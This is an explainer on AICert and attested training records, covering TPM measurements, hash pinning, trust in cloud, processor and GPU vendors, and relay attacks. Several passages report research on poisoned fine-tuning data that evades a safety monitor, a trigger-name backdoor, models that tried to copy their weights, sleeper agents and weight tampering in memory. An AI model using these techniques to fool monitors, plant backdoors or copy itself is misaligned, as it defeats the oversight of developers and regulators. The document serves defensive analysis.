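In the sample, PCRs 1, 2 and 3 all hold the value a register contains when the firmware has added only the standard marker for the end of its stage. The firmware on that machine reported no configuration data or extra drivers, so all the specific evidence about firmware is in PCR 0. The absence of configuration data makes exact matching easier, because PCR 1 on physical machines typically includes serial numbers, which would give every machine a different value.

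AICert requires PCRs 12 and 13 to be zero because software extends them only when someone overrides the built-in command line or adds a system extension. This check rules out late changes to a fixed image, but it may stop working after a systemd upgrade. The UAPI Group now lists a systemd service that extends several registers, including PCRs 12, 13 and 14, with a marker as the operating system takes over from the firmware. If Mithril OS adopted a version of systemd with this service, PCRs 12 and 13 would no longer be zero even on a machine nobody had tampered with, and PCR 14 would contain an entry before the server had recorded any inputs.

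### What the pinned identifiers cover

A name such as "TinyLlama" on Hugging Face refers to a repository whose owner can replace the files at any time. The README example therefore adds a 40-character commit identifier to the model's name and another to the dataset's. A commit identifier is a SHA-1 hash computed by Git, the version-control system behind these repositories. It covers a list of all the files in that version and their hashes, along with the author, the date and the preceding version. For a large file, the list usually points to a small text file that contains the large file's SHA-256 hash.

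The identifier thus fixes the contents of the whole repository, so hashing the 2,000-row data file alone won't reproduce it. A verifier who has only that file also needs the repository's file list to connect it to the identifier in the configuration. Somebody must also check that the downloaded bytes match the commit. If the server only requests a version from Hugging Face and records the identifier, the record relies on Hugging Face having sent the right file. If the server hashes the bytes it received, as Mithril's description of PCR 14 suggests, the verifier can check the file directly.

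Mithril's instructions for the manual comparison probably swap the names of two hash types. They tell users to look for SHA-256 hashes for GitHub commits and SHA-1 hashes for other input files, but Git commits normally use SHA-1, as both identifiers in the README do.

SHA-1 is also a weak choice for a new security tool because researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash in 2017. Nobody has shown how to make a second dataset that matches the hash of an existing one, so an outsider could not use this weakness to replace the Alpaca file. But a publisher could prepare two versions with the same hash in advance, show reviewers one and train on the other. Recording a SHA-256 hash of each downloaded file as well would prevent this.

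### The compute figure

The bill of materials also includes how much computation the run used. Aguirre and Millet point to rules that would require developers to state this figure, so regulators may care about it. AICert takes the figure from the trainer in Hugging Face's Transformers library, which Axolotl uses. Mithril Security considers this more accurate than multiplying the GPU's maximum speed by the training time, which gives only an upper bound.

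The trainer does not count operations on the GPU. The documentation of Kaira, a library that includes the same trainer, explains that it calls a function belonging to the model to compute the number for each forward and backward pass. Oumi, a toolkit for training models, accordingly calls the total an estimate. For a typical language model, the formula is roughly:

operations = 6 × weights × tokens

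Tokens are the word fragments that the model processes. For each token, the model uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations per weight, for a total of about six. The standard function doesn't count the weights that only convert tokens into numbers, or some other work, such as comparing tokens with each other and recomputing results on the GPU to save memory.

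If the 2,000 Alpaca examples averaged 200 tokens each, one pass over them would take about 6 × 1.1 billion parameters × 400,000 tokens, or 2.6 × 10^15 operations. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. If the job took a minute, the upper bound would be about 1.9 × 10^16 operations, seven times the trainer's estimate. The estimate is probably closer to the truth for an honest run. The upper bound may be more useful to a regulator checking that a developer stayed below a limit, because the hardware cannot exceed it.

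A verifier who has checked the server and the Axolotl container can reasonably believe that the trainer produced the reported number, but the TPM adds no measurement of its own. The number also leaves out all earlier training. According to its name, the TinyLlama checkpoint in the example had already seen three trillion tokens. By the same formula, its pretraining took about 2 × 10^22 operations, over seven million times as many as the fine-tuning pass. The number would also leave out any trial runs that the prover discarded.

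### The state of the project

Mithril lists "no slowdown" as a feature of AICert, which is plausible because the TPM handles a few short hashes before and after the run, while Axolotl trains at normal speed. Preparing the image and hashing the files take more time than the TPM's work.

AICert's makers described it as a demonstration, and it never got past that stage. The README and the documentation's home page, Mithril Security's *Welcome to AICert!*, both carry warnings not to use it in production. At the launch, Aguirre and Millet acknowledged that no third party had audited it and that its robustness was untested. It could use only data that was publicly available online, which excluded confidential datasets, where a training record would be most valuable. Aguirre and Millet planned to extend it to other cloud providers and to Azure's confidential GPUs. The README already uses the word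 "enclaves", which usually means TEEs, for machines running Mithril OS, but the default machine is an ordinary virtual machine with a virtual TPM.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked the repository in May 2025 and gives June 25, 2024 as the date of the last code change, four weeks before the public announcement. It found 15 stars, two copies made by other users and no tagged release, although Millet had presented the tool as version 1.0. Later changes are possible, but H Company, a French developer of AI agents, had bought Mithril, the company behind the project, in the second half of 2024. Sifted's *H Company quietly acquires open-source AI agents startup* (2025) reports that Mithril's founder, Daniel Huynh, had moved its resources to a web-automation tool early that year, before AICert's launch. H's chief executive later told Sifted, in *Secretive AI startup H Company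 releases series of new agents* (2025), that the purchase was mainly for security expertise, and did not mention AICert.

*AIBoMGen* (2026) has the same aim and presents an open-source training platform that hashes each job's datasets, base model, settings and outputs, records its software environment and training logs, and produces a signed AI bill of materials. The root of trust is the platform itself, acting as a neutral observer, so a verifier has to trust whoever runs the platform to record the job honestly.

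## What does a valid record prove about the model?

A valid record is evidence only of which files went into a training run and which weights came out. According to Mithril Security's technical overview, AICert can certify only that a specific piece of code ran on some data, so someone has to check the contents of both independently. Other descriptions of AICert include much broader claims, such as that it ensures models are free of backdoors and copyrighted text.

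### From a signature to a conclusion

Take a record like the one for TinyLlama. Let a be the hash of the base model, b the hash of the dataset, c the hash of the configuration file and w the hash of the finished weights. Let S be all the measured software, from the kernel to the training program. The verifier has checked the quote's signature, replayed the log, and compared the boot measurements with a list from a trusted source. Getting from there to a conclusion takes five steps, and each needs an assumption:

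1. A genuine TPM signed the quote. This assumes that the certifier checked the attestation key properly and that nobody has extracted it.
2. The log lists exactly the measurements that the TPM received since its last reset. This assumes that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash, and that the TPM resets only when the machine does.
3. The machine loaded S. This assumes that the manufacturer's first code was honest and that every later stage measured the next one before running it.
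4. S, and nothing else, sent the TPM the hashes a, b, c and w. This assumes that no other program or person could use the TPM, and that nobody altered S while it ran.
5. S computed a, b and c from the files it trained on, and w from the file that training produced. This assumes that the code of S does what a reviewer thinks it does.

A valid record lets the verifier conclude that, if the hardware and the measured software behaved as assumed, software S read inputs with hashes a, b and c and wrote weights with hash w.

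The verifier can check the signature and the replay by calculation. Most of the other steps depend on reading code or trusting somebody, and the last step matters most. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024), a system that uses TEEs to sign statements about models, makes this dependence explicit. Its verifier keeps a list of approved programs and the kind of statement each may produce. It rejects a statement from any other program, even if the signature is valid, because the same four hashes would mean something different if they came from a program that only copied files.

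A valid record does not prove that the model learned anything from the dataset. Suppose the configuration file sets the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, to zero. The training program S still reads the dataset, runs, and writes out a model, but the model has learned nothing from the data. The record is valid and every hash in it is correct, so a verifier would notice the problem only by reading the configuration file.

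### Claims that go further

Mithril Security warns on AICert's home page that the tool does not audit code or data for threats and that users must inspect AICert itself. On the same page, though, the company promises "irrefutable proof of model provenance" and says that builders can prove they used no copyrighted, biased or non-consensual personal data. In the launch article, Aguirre and Millet wrote that a verifier could confirm that the fine-tuning "did not introduce any backdoors", but they also admitted that the project had yet to address poisoned models and datasets.

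"Irrefutable" is wrong for a conclusion that begins with "if". The other claims fare differently depending on whether the verifier can read the inputs.

| Claim | From the record alone | If the verifier can also read the code and data |
|---|---|---|
| S read these inputs and wrote these weights | Yes, under the assumptions above | Yes, under the same assumptions |
| A particular file was among the inputs | Only if the verifier has that file | Yes |
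| A particular passage was not in the fine-tuning data | No | Yes for exact copies, less surely for paraphrases |
| The builder had permission to use all the fine-tuning data | No | No, this needs licences or other outside evidence |
| People consented to the use of their personal data | No | No, this needs evidence of consent |
| The model never learned from copyrighted text | No | No, the base model may have |
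| The model has no backdoor | No | No |

Permission and consent depend on how somebody obtained a text, and the text itself rarely shows whether they were given. "No copyrighted data" is also an odd promise, since openly licensed text is usually still under copyright. A buyer or a court wants to know whether the builder had the right to use the text. A record can help by establishing which files the licences have to cover.

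Mithril Security's more modest claim, that a bill of materials makes it harder to inject backdoors into the weights, is correct. If an insider edited a model after its recorded run, as Mithril edited GPT-J-6B to make PoisonGPT, the edited file would no longer have the hash w. The insider would have to put the backdoor into the recorded code, data or base model instead, where an investigator could later look for it.

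### Harm that a reader of the data can miss

One person could read the 2,000 rows of the Alpaca file in a few days, but larger datasets need automated screening. Two studies from late 2026 suggest that neither human reading nor automated screening is enough.

In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe their experiment at Anthropic as a deliberately one-sided game. They told a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would act on aims its developers did not intend. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses on its own training data, and Claude could practise against it. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play.

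Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, adds that Claude produced nine such datasets, and that the monitor judged examples one at a time and tolerated a small number of bad ones. The researchers saw misalignment in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Some of the resulting models tried to expand their capabilities, and in a few tests they tried to copy their weights. Claude could keep revising until something passed, so the "every time" in Voss's title is not the rate at which the monitor misses bad data. Anthropic has other defences besides this monitor and never deployed the models.

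The one-sided game is fairly realistic for training records, though, because a dishonest prover who knows which monitor a regulator uses can also practise against it. The regulator could keep its monitor private. If somebody has kept the data, the regulator could also screen it again years later with a better monitor, using the recorded hash to check that the files haven't changed.

The other study concerns data that a reviewer examines one source at a time. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers. The 5,000 requests all contained the name Michael, and the replies contained only numbers. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these poisoned lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written without the German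 instruction, for users with other names or no name. A copy fine-tuned on the mixture gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

Longer training does not account for this. When the researchers trained on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as they had used for the mixture, the model still produced no German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate reached 4% at most.

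Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation. In the poisoned lists, the name and the number task always appear together, so training can attribute the German to either, and it favours the task. The clean lists contain the task without any German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. If the clean lists match the poisoned ones closely, their simplified model gives the strength of the backdoor as

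L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + n_c))

Here n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and a and c are constants, not hashes, for how strongly training resists attributing the German to the task and to the name. The paper uses illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples gives 1/(1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 0.76. The formula is a hypothesis, and it does not explain why one of the tested models learned the backdoor from poisoned data alone when there was enough of it.

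The effect on harmful behaviour was smaller than the effect on answering in German, which is harmless. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming the test that graded its work, under a system prompt (standing instructions) that asked it to. After training on 970 of these examples, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions under that prompt, against 4.3% before training. When only a fifth of the examples were poisoned, the rate rose to 15.7% under that prompt and was 4.5% under an ordinary one. These are each run's highest rates. Apart from a small image classifier, the study tested only two small language models, using poison the researchers made themselves, and it did not test pretraining.

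Still, the result means that a verifier can't conclude that a combination of datasets is harmless just because each dataset in the record has been certified harmless. The record does identify the whole combination, so a reviewer with access to the files could train a trial model on all of it and test that model. The tests would need to include the right trigger, since a reviewer who never mentioned Michael would have seen no German.

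Other papers also report that filters can miss poisoned training data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 benign ones and tested a range of filters. Most found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. F1 accounts for both missed examples and false alarms, and a perfect filter scores 1. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) uses only data that has already passed a keyword filter and an AI judge briefed on the attack.

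### Records of secret data

AICert worked only with public data, so anyone could download the files and hash them. Aguirre and Millet note that a verifier needs access to the data to check that it matches the recorded hash. If a hospital fine-tunes a model on patient files and publishes only their hash, an outsider can't tell from the hash whether the data was patient files or pirated novels.

The hash still has some value because it commits the hospital to one dataset. If a court later orders the hospital to produce the data, an altered version would not match the hash, though the hospital could say that it has deleted the original. A hash also lets anyone who can guess a file's entire contents confirm the guess, which is a real risk for short or predictable files. Mixing a secret random value into the hash prevents this.

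A trusted party could read the data in confidence and sign a certificate that includes its hash. *Laminator*, by Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, allows such certificates for properties that no program can compute, such as where data came from. The verifier then relies on the certifier's honesty and diligence instead of the prover's, and a valid signature does not show how carefully the certifier checked the data.

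For properties that a program can compute, the prover can run an attested test. Measured software reads the secret data and releases only the answer, signed together with the data's hash. *Laminator* does this for the proportions of groups in a dataset. In simplified form, the verifier receives two signed statements:

- Sign("distribution", P, h(D))
- Sign("training", h(M), h(D), h(T))

D is the dataset, P the measured proportions, M the finished model, T the training configuration and h the hash function. Because h(D) appears in both statements, the verifier can conclude that the model came from a run on data with proportions P, without seeing any of the data. Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023) explain in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* that the statements have to be joined because a prover could otherwise pass the test with a balanced dataset and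 train the model on a different one.

That earlier paper tried to avoid special hardware by inferring the proportions from the model's weights. The verifier trained many comparison models on data with known proportions, then trained a classifier to recognise differences in proportion from the first layer's weights. The error rates were too high to use this method alone, so the paper added compute-intensive cryptography. Counting inside measured software is simpler and exact. *Laminator* uses Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, but a TPM could sign the same kind of statement under the assumptions listed earlier.

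The value of such a test depends on its question and the labels in the data. If a program counts the entries marked "female" in a column that the prover filled in, the signed answer is an accurate count of those labels, even if the labels are wrong. An attested program could also run a safety monitor over secret data, but the monitor would still have the weaknesses that Balcells Obeso and colleagues found. A more promising use might be to compare secret training data with a safety institute's secret test questions and report only how many overlap, which would address the worry that developers train on the tests.

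### The base model's own history

In the TinyLlama record, a hash identifies the base model exactly but contains no information about how it was made. The record covers only the fine-tuning data, not any pirated books or backdoors in the far larger pretraining data. Fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. In Anthropic's sleeper-agent experiment, the hidden behaviour survived safety training.

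If somebody recorded the run that made the base model, that second record can show how the model was made. Its output hash should equal a, the base model's hash. The verifier can then trace the earlier run's inputs in the same way, continuing until reaching either a run that started from random weights or a model with no record. For nearly every base model now in use, the search stops at the base model itself, because nobody recorded its pretraining and it can't be recorded afterwards.

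Every step that changes the file needs its own record, even if it does no training. Converting a model to another file format or rounding its weights to save memory changes its hash, so one unrecorded conversion breaks the chain of records. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models, with linked records for five stages: continued pretraining, fine-tuning, file conversion, deployment and evaluation. Each stage writes a manifest next to the files it describes, which keeps the history with the model, and sends a copy to a central registry. The manifests are ordinary files without hardware attestation, so a verifier has to trust the team that wrote them, but the same layout would suit attested records.

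Where a link is missing, a verifier can look for evidence in the models themselves. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a way to check whether one model descends from another. The check doesn't establish how the earlier model was made, and according to the paper, the authority running it may be unable to confirm which dataset the fine-tuning used.

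### The model that users actually reach

Aguirre and Millet also point out that after an auditor correctly certifies one model, the provider may put a different one into production. Someone who downloads the weights can check for this by hashing them and comparing the result with w, but someone who uses the model over the internet receives only its answers and can't make this check.

The server can supply the missing link by measuring the weights as it loads them, as BlindLlama did. If its quote contains w, the user can connect the server to the training record. *Laminator* goes further and signs each answer:

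Sign("inference", h(M), h(I), h(O))

I is the user's input and O is the model's output. Combined with the earlier statements, this statement lets a user conclude that a particular answer came from a model whose training data had proportions P. It also gives the user evidence to show others later, which a check at the start of a connection does not. The overhead is harder to justify because producing one answer takes far less computation than training. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues expected the overhead to be relatively small for every kind of statement except this one.

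A chain that starts only at deployment, by contrast, does not show which datasets and training steps shaped the model's behaviour. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its prototype, which ties a deployed model to a verified checkpoint, and proposes adding signed information about the datasets and training steps to the checkpoint. With both the deployment link and the signed information, a user could trace an answer back to recorded data, although this would not rule out other, unrecorded runs by the same developer.

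Models with the same weights can behave differently. In the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, one set of weights gave misaligned answers 15.7% of the time under one system prompt and 4.5% under another. A provider could therefore serve the recorded model but change its behaviour by changing the system prompt. To cover this, the server's quote has to include measurements of the system prompt and the serving software along with w.

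## Which companies and components must the verifier trust?

Every assumption behind a training record is about somebody's hardware or software. BlindLlama's *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)* defines a component as trusted if a bug or vulnerability in it could affect the application. The list of companies the verifier must trust therefore includes honest ones with faulty products.

| Party | What it supplies | What it could falsify |
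|---|---|---|
| TPM maker | The TPM and the certificate for its endorsement key | Any quote, by certifying a key that is not in a TPM |
| Firmware maker | The first code the machine runs | All boot measurements, by loading altered software and reporting the hashes of the genuine version |
| Processor maker | The processor and, for confidential virtual machines, the key that signs hardware reports | What the measured code actually does, and any hardware report |
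| Cloud provider | The physical machine, the software that runs virtual machines on it and usually a virtual TPM | Quotes, boot measurements and the contents of an ordinary virtual machine's memory |
| Author of the system image | The operating system and the program that hashes the files | The recorded hashes of the inputs and the weights |
| Author of the checking tool | The verifier's program and its list of acceptable values | The verdict, even on a record that is otherwise honest |

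Outsiders can catch some of these falsehoods more easily than others. If the system image and the checking tool are open source, a reviewer can read both, and another team can write a second checking tool from the public TPM standard. But if a TPM maker or a cloud provider misuses its signing key, the forged quote looks exactly like a real one.

Mithril Security's trust model for AICert names three parties: the AI builder, AICert itself and the cloud provider. The tool is meant to remove blind trust in the builder. The company acknowledges that users must still trust that its system image, server and checking tool contain no backdoors, and it treats the cloud provider as trusted. On Azure, Microsoft supplies the machine, the firmware and the virtual TPM, so it fills three rows of the table. A dishonest Microsoft employee with enough access could forge an entire AICert record alone.

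### Separate chips, firmware TPMs and virtual TPMs

The TPM standard specifies how a TPM responds to commands, and manufacturers have several ways of building one.

A separate-chip TPM has its own small processor and storage, and connects to the main processor through slow wiring on the motherboard. Its keys stay inside the chip even if an attacker controls all the software on the machine. The wiring is its weakness, because someone with physical access can attach another computer to it, and the chip cannot detect which computer is sending commands.

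A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected part of the main processor. Intel and AMD both offer one. It has no exposed wires, and the verifier must trust one fewer company because the processor maker also makes the TPM. But a flaw in the protected part of the processor can expose the TPM's keys.

A virtual TPM is software that imitates a TPM for one virtual machine. Its keys and registers are data in memory, so its security depends on who can read or change that memory.

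| Kind of TPM | Who certifies it | Who is best placed to forge a quote |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | TPM maker | Someone with physical access to the motherboard |
| Firmware TPM | Processor maker | Someone who breaks into the processor's protected area |
| Virtual TPM run by the cloud provider | Cloud provider | The provider's own staff, or an intruder with their access |
| Virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine | Processor maker, through a signed report that covers the TPM's key | Someone who breaks the processor's protection, or the author of the TPM software |

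For a training record, whether a separate TPM chip is stronger evidence than a virtual TPM depends on who owns the machine. A prover who trains in its own server room has unlimited time to tamper with the chip. A prover who rents from Azure has no physical access to the machine, and would need Microsoft's help or a serious break-in to forge a quote. For a small company's fine-tuning run, an independent provider's virtual TPM may therefore be better evidence than a chip on the company's own premises. Azure's virtual TPM would be very weak evidence if Microsoft were the prover.

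### Azure's ordinary virtual TPM

Azure offers virtual TPMs for ordinary virtual machines through Trusted Launch. According to Microsoft, each virtual machine gets its own TPM, which runs "in a secure environment outside the reach of any VM". The virtual machine's firmware and operating system send measurements to this TPM as they would to a physical chip. Malware in the virtual machine can't read the TPM's keys or reset its protected registers.

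These limits do not apply to the provider. The extend rule restricts the software that sends commands to a TPM, but here the PCRs are variables in a program that Microsoft runs. Someone who controls that program could write any value into a PCR, restore an old state or copy the attestation key.

A certificate for a virtual TPM's key doesn't remove the need to trust the cloud provider that runs the TPM. A chip maker's certificate links a key to a physical chip that should never release it, but a cloud provider's certificate for a TPM it runs itself shows only that the provider claims the key as its own. BlindLlama found no certificate for Azure's attestation key, though Microsoft's reference for confidential virtual machines now lists one at a fixed place in the virtual TPM's storage.

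A provider could instead tie the virtual TPM to a physical one. The documentation of EVE-OS, an operating system for computers outside data centres, describes how a hardware TPM creates an attestation key and uses it to sign the virtual TPM's endorsement key. A verifier can then ask the hardware TPM for evidence about the software that runs the virtual one. To interpret this evidence, the verifier needs a list of acceptable hashes for the host's software. A large cloud provider may change this list often and may not want to publish it.

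### A virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine

On Azure's confidential virtual machines, the virtual TPM is inside the hardware-protected boundary. Microsoft adds a layer of its own software between the guest operating system and the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines. enclaive's *Raw Attestation with paravirtualized TPM*, a vendor's technical guide, explains that this layer runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the same hardware protection covers it. AMD's SEV-SNP provides four privilege levels, numbered 0 to 3, within one virtual machine, and slides from FOSDEM (2026), an open-source software conference, mention their use for virtual TPMs. The TPM software can run at a more privileged level than the guest operating system, which then can't read the TPM's keys.

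On an AMD machine, the evidence comes together like this:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a launch measurement, L, which is a hash of the machine's initial contents.
2. The virtual TPM's public attestation key, AK, goes into a block of data, R.
3. Microsoft's layer hashes R and asks the processor for a signed report that includes the hash.
4. The layer stores the report in the virtual TPM, where software in the virtual machine can read it.
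5. When a verifier sends a nonce, the virtual TPM signs a quote with the private half of AK.

In simplified form, the verifier receives two signed statements:

- Sign_processor(L, H(R)), where R contains AK
- Sign_AK(hash of the PCR values, nonce)

The verifier checks AMD's signature on the hardware report, hashes R and compares the result with the report. It then checks that the AK in R is the key that signed the quote. A program hosted by Hack Liberty (2022) makes this kind of comparison for both AMD and Intel machines. Docs.rs' *Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, the documentation for a software package that handles Intel TDX on Azure, warns that the verifier has to check the link between the hardware report and the quote. Otherwise, a prover can combine a genuine hardware report with a quote from an unrelated TPM.

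The hardware report is created when the virtual machine starts, so it is not fresh. A package description on Lib.rs recommends getting freshness from the quote's nonce. According to enclaive, users on Amazon's and Google's clouds can put their own random data directly into the AMD report, while on Azure the data comes through the virtual TPM. The attestation key (AK) is therefore especially important on Azure, because an attacker who copied the private key once could forge new quotes that the old hardware report would still support.

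If the processor's protection works, Microsoft's administrators and the hypervisor can no longer alter the virtual TPM's registers or read its keys. But Microsoft still wrote the layer that contains the virtual TPM. L identifies the exact version of that layer, but the verifier also needs a reason to trust that version. In 2024, Microsoft published the source code of OpenHCL, a newer layer of this kind. Source code helps only if a reviewer can build it and get the L that appears in the report.

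Microsoft also offers a service, Azure Attestation, that checks the evidence and issues a signed verdict, so a verifier who relies on it is trusting Microsoft to judge its own machines. Microsoft's *Leverage virtual TPMs in Azure confidential VMs* says that customers can instead verify the raw AMD report themselves. For Azure machines with Intel TDX, Intel (2025) has a service that checks the virtual TPM's evidence, including boot measurements and files that Linux measured later.

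The TPM can also depend on the provider to protect its stored secrets. A normal virtual TPM has to keep its keys between restarts, so Azure saves its state in encrypted form. According to Microsoft, Azure Attestation checks the hardware report at startup and issues a token that releases the decryption keys from a key-management service. Anyone who could make these services release the keys improperly could try to copy the TPM. Loutfi (2023) announced an alternative from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, in which the virtual TPM keeps no state between restarts. This suits a training record because AICert creates a new virtual machine for every run. The prover has to save the hardware report with the record, since the attestation key disappears with the machine.

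### A genuine TPM in the wrong machine

A valid quote shows that some genuine TPM signed it, but that TPM may not be in the machine that did the work. Suppose a prover has an honest machine, H, and a rogue machine, R. When the verifier sends a nonce to R, R forwards it to H and passes back H's quote. The signature, the nonce and the PCR values are all correct. Bryan Parno named this the cuckoo attack in 2008.

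Relaying is a serious problem for a customer who is about to send secret data to R. AICert protects against this by putting the certificate hash in PCR 15.

Simple relaying does less damage to a training record. The approved software on H records only weights it produced, so R can't get the hash of its own weights into H's registers. The prover can obtain only a true record of a run on H, though this could still mislead a regulator about where the run took place.

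A prover who controls a TPM directly can fake the whole record. The prover could wire a separate TPM chip to R, reset it, and send it all the measurements from an honest boot in order, followed by the hash of a dataset that nobody used and the hash of weights made elsewhere. In the toy example with small numbers, extending a register with 4 and then 9 gives 421 whether or not the programs with those measurements ever ran. The log would replay correctly and the endorsement certificate would be genuine, even though the approved software never started.

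Several remedies exist:

- **Platform certificates.** The computer's manufacturer signs a statement that links the TPM's endorsement key to one particular computer. This tells the verifier where the TPM was when it left the factory, but it doesn't stop the owner from rewiring it.
- **Inspection.** Someone the verifier trusts visits the machine, notes the TPM's endorsement key and seals the case. This is slow, but it also works for older hardware.
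- **A TPM inside the processor.** A firmware TPM has no exposed connection to rewire.
- **A link to the processor's signature.** On Azure's confidential virtual machines, the processor signs a hash that covers the virtual TPM's key, together with the measurement of the software that holds it.
- **Timing.** A verifier could reject answers that take too long, because relaying adds delay.

The verifier is unlikely to be able to tell how far away an existing TPM is by timing its responses. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so they can travel 1,000 kilometres and back in 10 milliseconds. If the time a TPM needs to sign a quote varies by that much, the verifier can't distinguish a TPM in the same room from one 1,000 kilometres away.

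The link to the processor's signature seems the most practical remedy for rented machines because nobody has to visit them, but it may not identify the individual processor. The FOSDEM slides list Amazon's cloud as using an AMD signing key based partly on a seed for the cloud provider, whereas Azure uses a key tied to the chip. According to enclaive, the chip's own key comes from a secret embedded in the hardware. The remedy also makes the processor's signature a single point of failure. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged Intel TDX reports by attaching a small device to a server's memory.

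### Evidence about the graphics processors

A TPM can record the hash of a GPU's driver, because the driver is a file that the host computer loads. The TPM doesn't measure the GPU's own firmware or the weights held in the GPU's memory during training. If someone altered the firmware to change a few weights halfway through a run, the server would hash the altered result at the end and the record would pass every check.

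The GPU therefore has to supply its own evidence. According to Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), Nvidia has built hardware support for confidential computing into its GPUs since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. AICert's default GPU, the A100, is one generation older, so an AICert record made on it contains no evidence from the GPU itself.

On an H100, attestation works roughly like this:

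1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each GPU a unique private key, stored in the chip's fuses, and signs a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU starts, it measures its firmware and parts of its hardware configuration.
3. The driver inside the confidential virtual machine opens a secure session with the GPU. It uses SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry standard that lets the parts of a computer authenticate each other. The driver and the GPU exchange temporary public keys, and the GPU proves its identity with a key that traces back to Nvidia's certificate. Both then compute the same secret session keys. The hypervisor passes the messages along but can't work out those keys.
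4. Software in the virtual machine sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a signed report of its measurements.
5. A checking program verifies the signature and the nonce, confirms that Nvidia hasn't revoked the certificate, and compares the measurements with reference values from Nvidia. The program can run locally, or Nvidia's remote attestation service can do the check and return a signed result.
6. If the check succeeds, software in the virtual machine marks the GPU as ready for work.

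The session keys then protect data moving between the virtual machine and the GPU. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) notes that AI applications can run unmodified in this mode, although Nvidia had to change the drivers substantially and add dedicated hardware to the GPU. The drivers run in the virtual machine, so its TPM can measure them in the usual way.

Before training starts, the measured software should extend the hash of the GPU's report into a PCR that cannot be reset, so that the training record links the GPU to the virtual machine. Otherwise the verifier has separate evidence about each, with nothing to connect them. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* describes an attack called TEE.fail that exploited such a gap. Nvidia's reports did not identify the virtual machine that was using the GPU, so an attacker could take a valid report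 from another GPU and present it as evidence for a machine without the protection described in the report. TEE.fail also forged the processor's evidence. The verifier can rely on the measured driver to know which GPU it has a session with if the processor's evidence is sound, but a genuine GPU report cannot make up for forged processor evidence.

The verifier must place most of its trust in Nvidia, which makes the GPU, certifies its key, writes its firmware, publishes the reference values and runs the remote checking service. A verifier can run the checks locally, but the reference values still come from Nvidia. Gu and colleagues point out that a user can enable the system easily, but outside researchers face proprietary components and undocumented functions.

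Verifiers may need NVIDIA's help even when there has been no attack. An NVIDIA advisory describes an attestation failure that only the company can identify as harmless. When a Hopper GPU has a faulty memory channel, a repair procedure can permanently switch the channel off. The GPU then works normally, but its measurements change. Drivers older than r550.127.05 do not accept the new measurements as valid, so attestation fails with a message about mismatched measurements.

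Training usually needs more than one GPU, and each one needs its own report. In a standard server with eight H100s, four switch chips connect the GPUs, so a careful verifier has twelve devices to check. Hopper's protected mode for such servers gives all eight GPUs to one virtual machine and encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs. It leaves the direct links between GPUs unencrypted, so the verifier has to assume that nobody tampered with the board. Blackwell, the next generation, can encrypt those links. In January 2026 Nvidia presented its Vera Rubin system as the first to extend this protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. These are Nvidia's own descriptions, and outside researchers have had far less time to examine the newer designs than Hopper.

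### Changing a model's weights in memory

In October 2026 Eclypsium, which sells hardware and firmware security products, published a demonstration of what can happen below the software that a TPM normally measures. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) presents it as joint work with Nvidia. CNN reported it in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026).

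According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of the CNN story, the attacker needs access to one of two supporting devices in the server, and certain security settings must be off. One device is the data processing unit, a network device with its own processor. The other is the baseboard management controller, a small computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. An attacker who controls the data processing unit can then read and change the server's memory.

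The researchers used this kind of access to alter the weights of a running model remotely. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes one altered model that gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan and another that advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home instead of seeking immediate care. Eclypsium said that the attack took less than a minute and that users would not notice it. Its report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), describes an "integrity gap" between the verified file and the model in memory that produces the answers.

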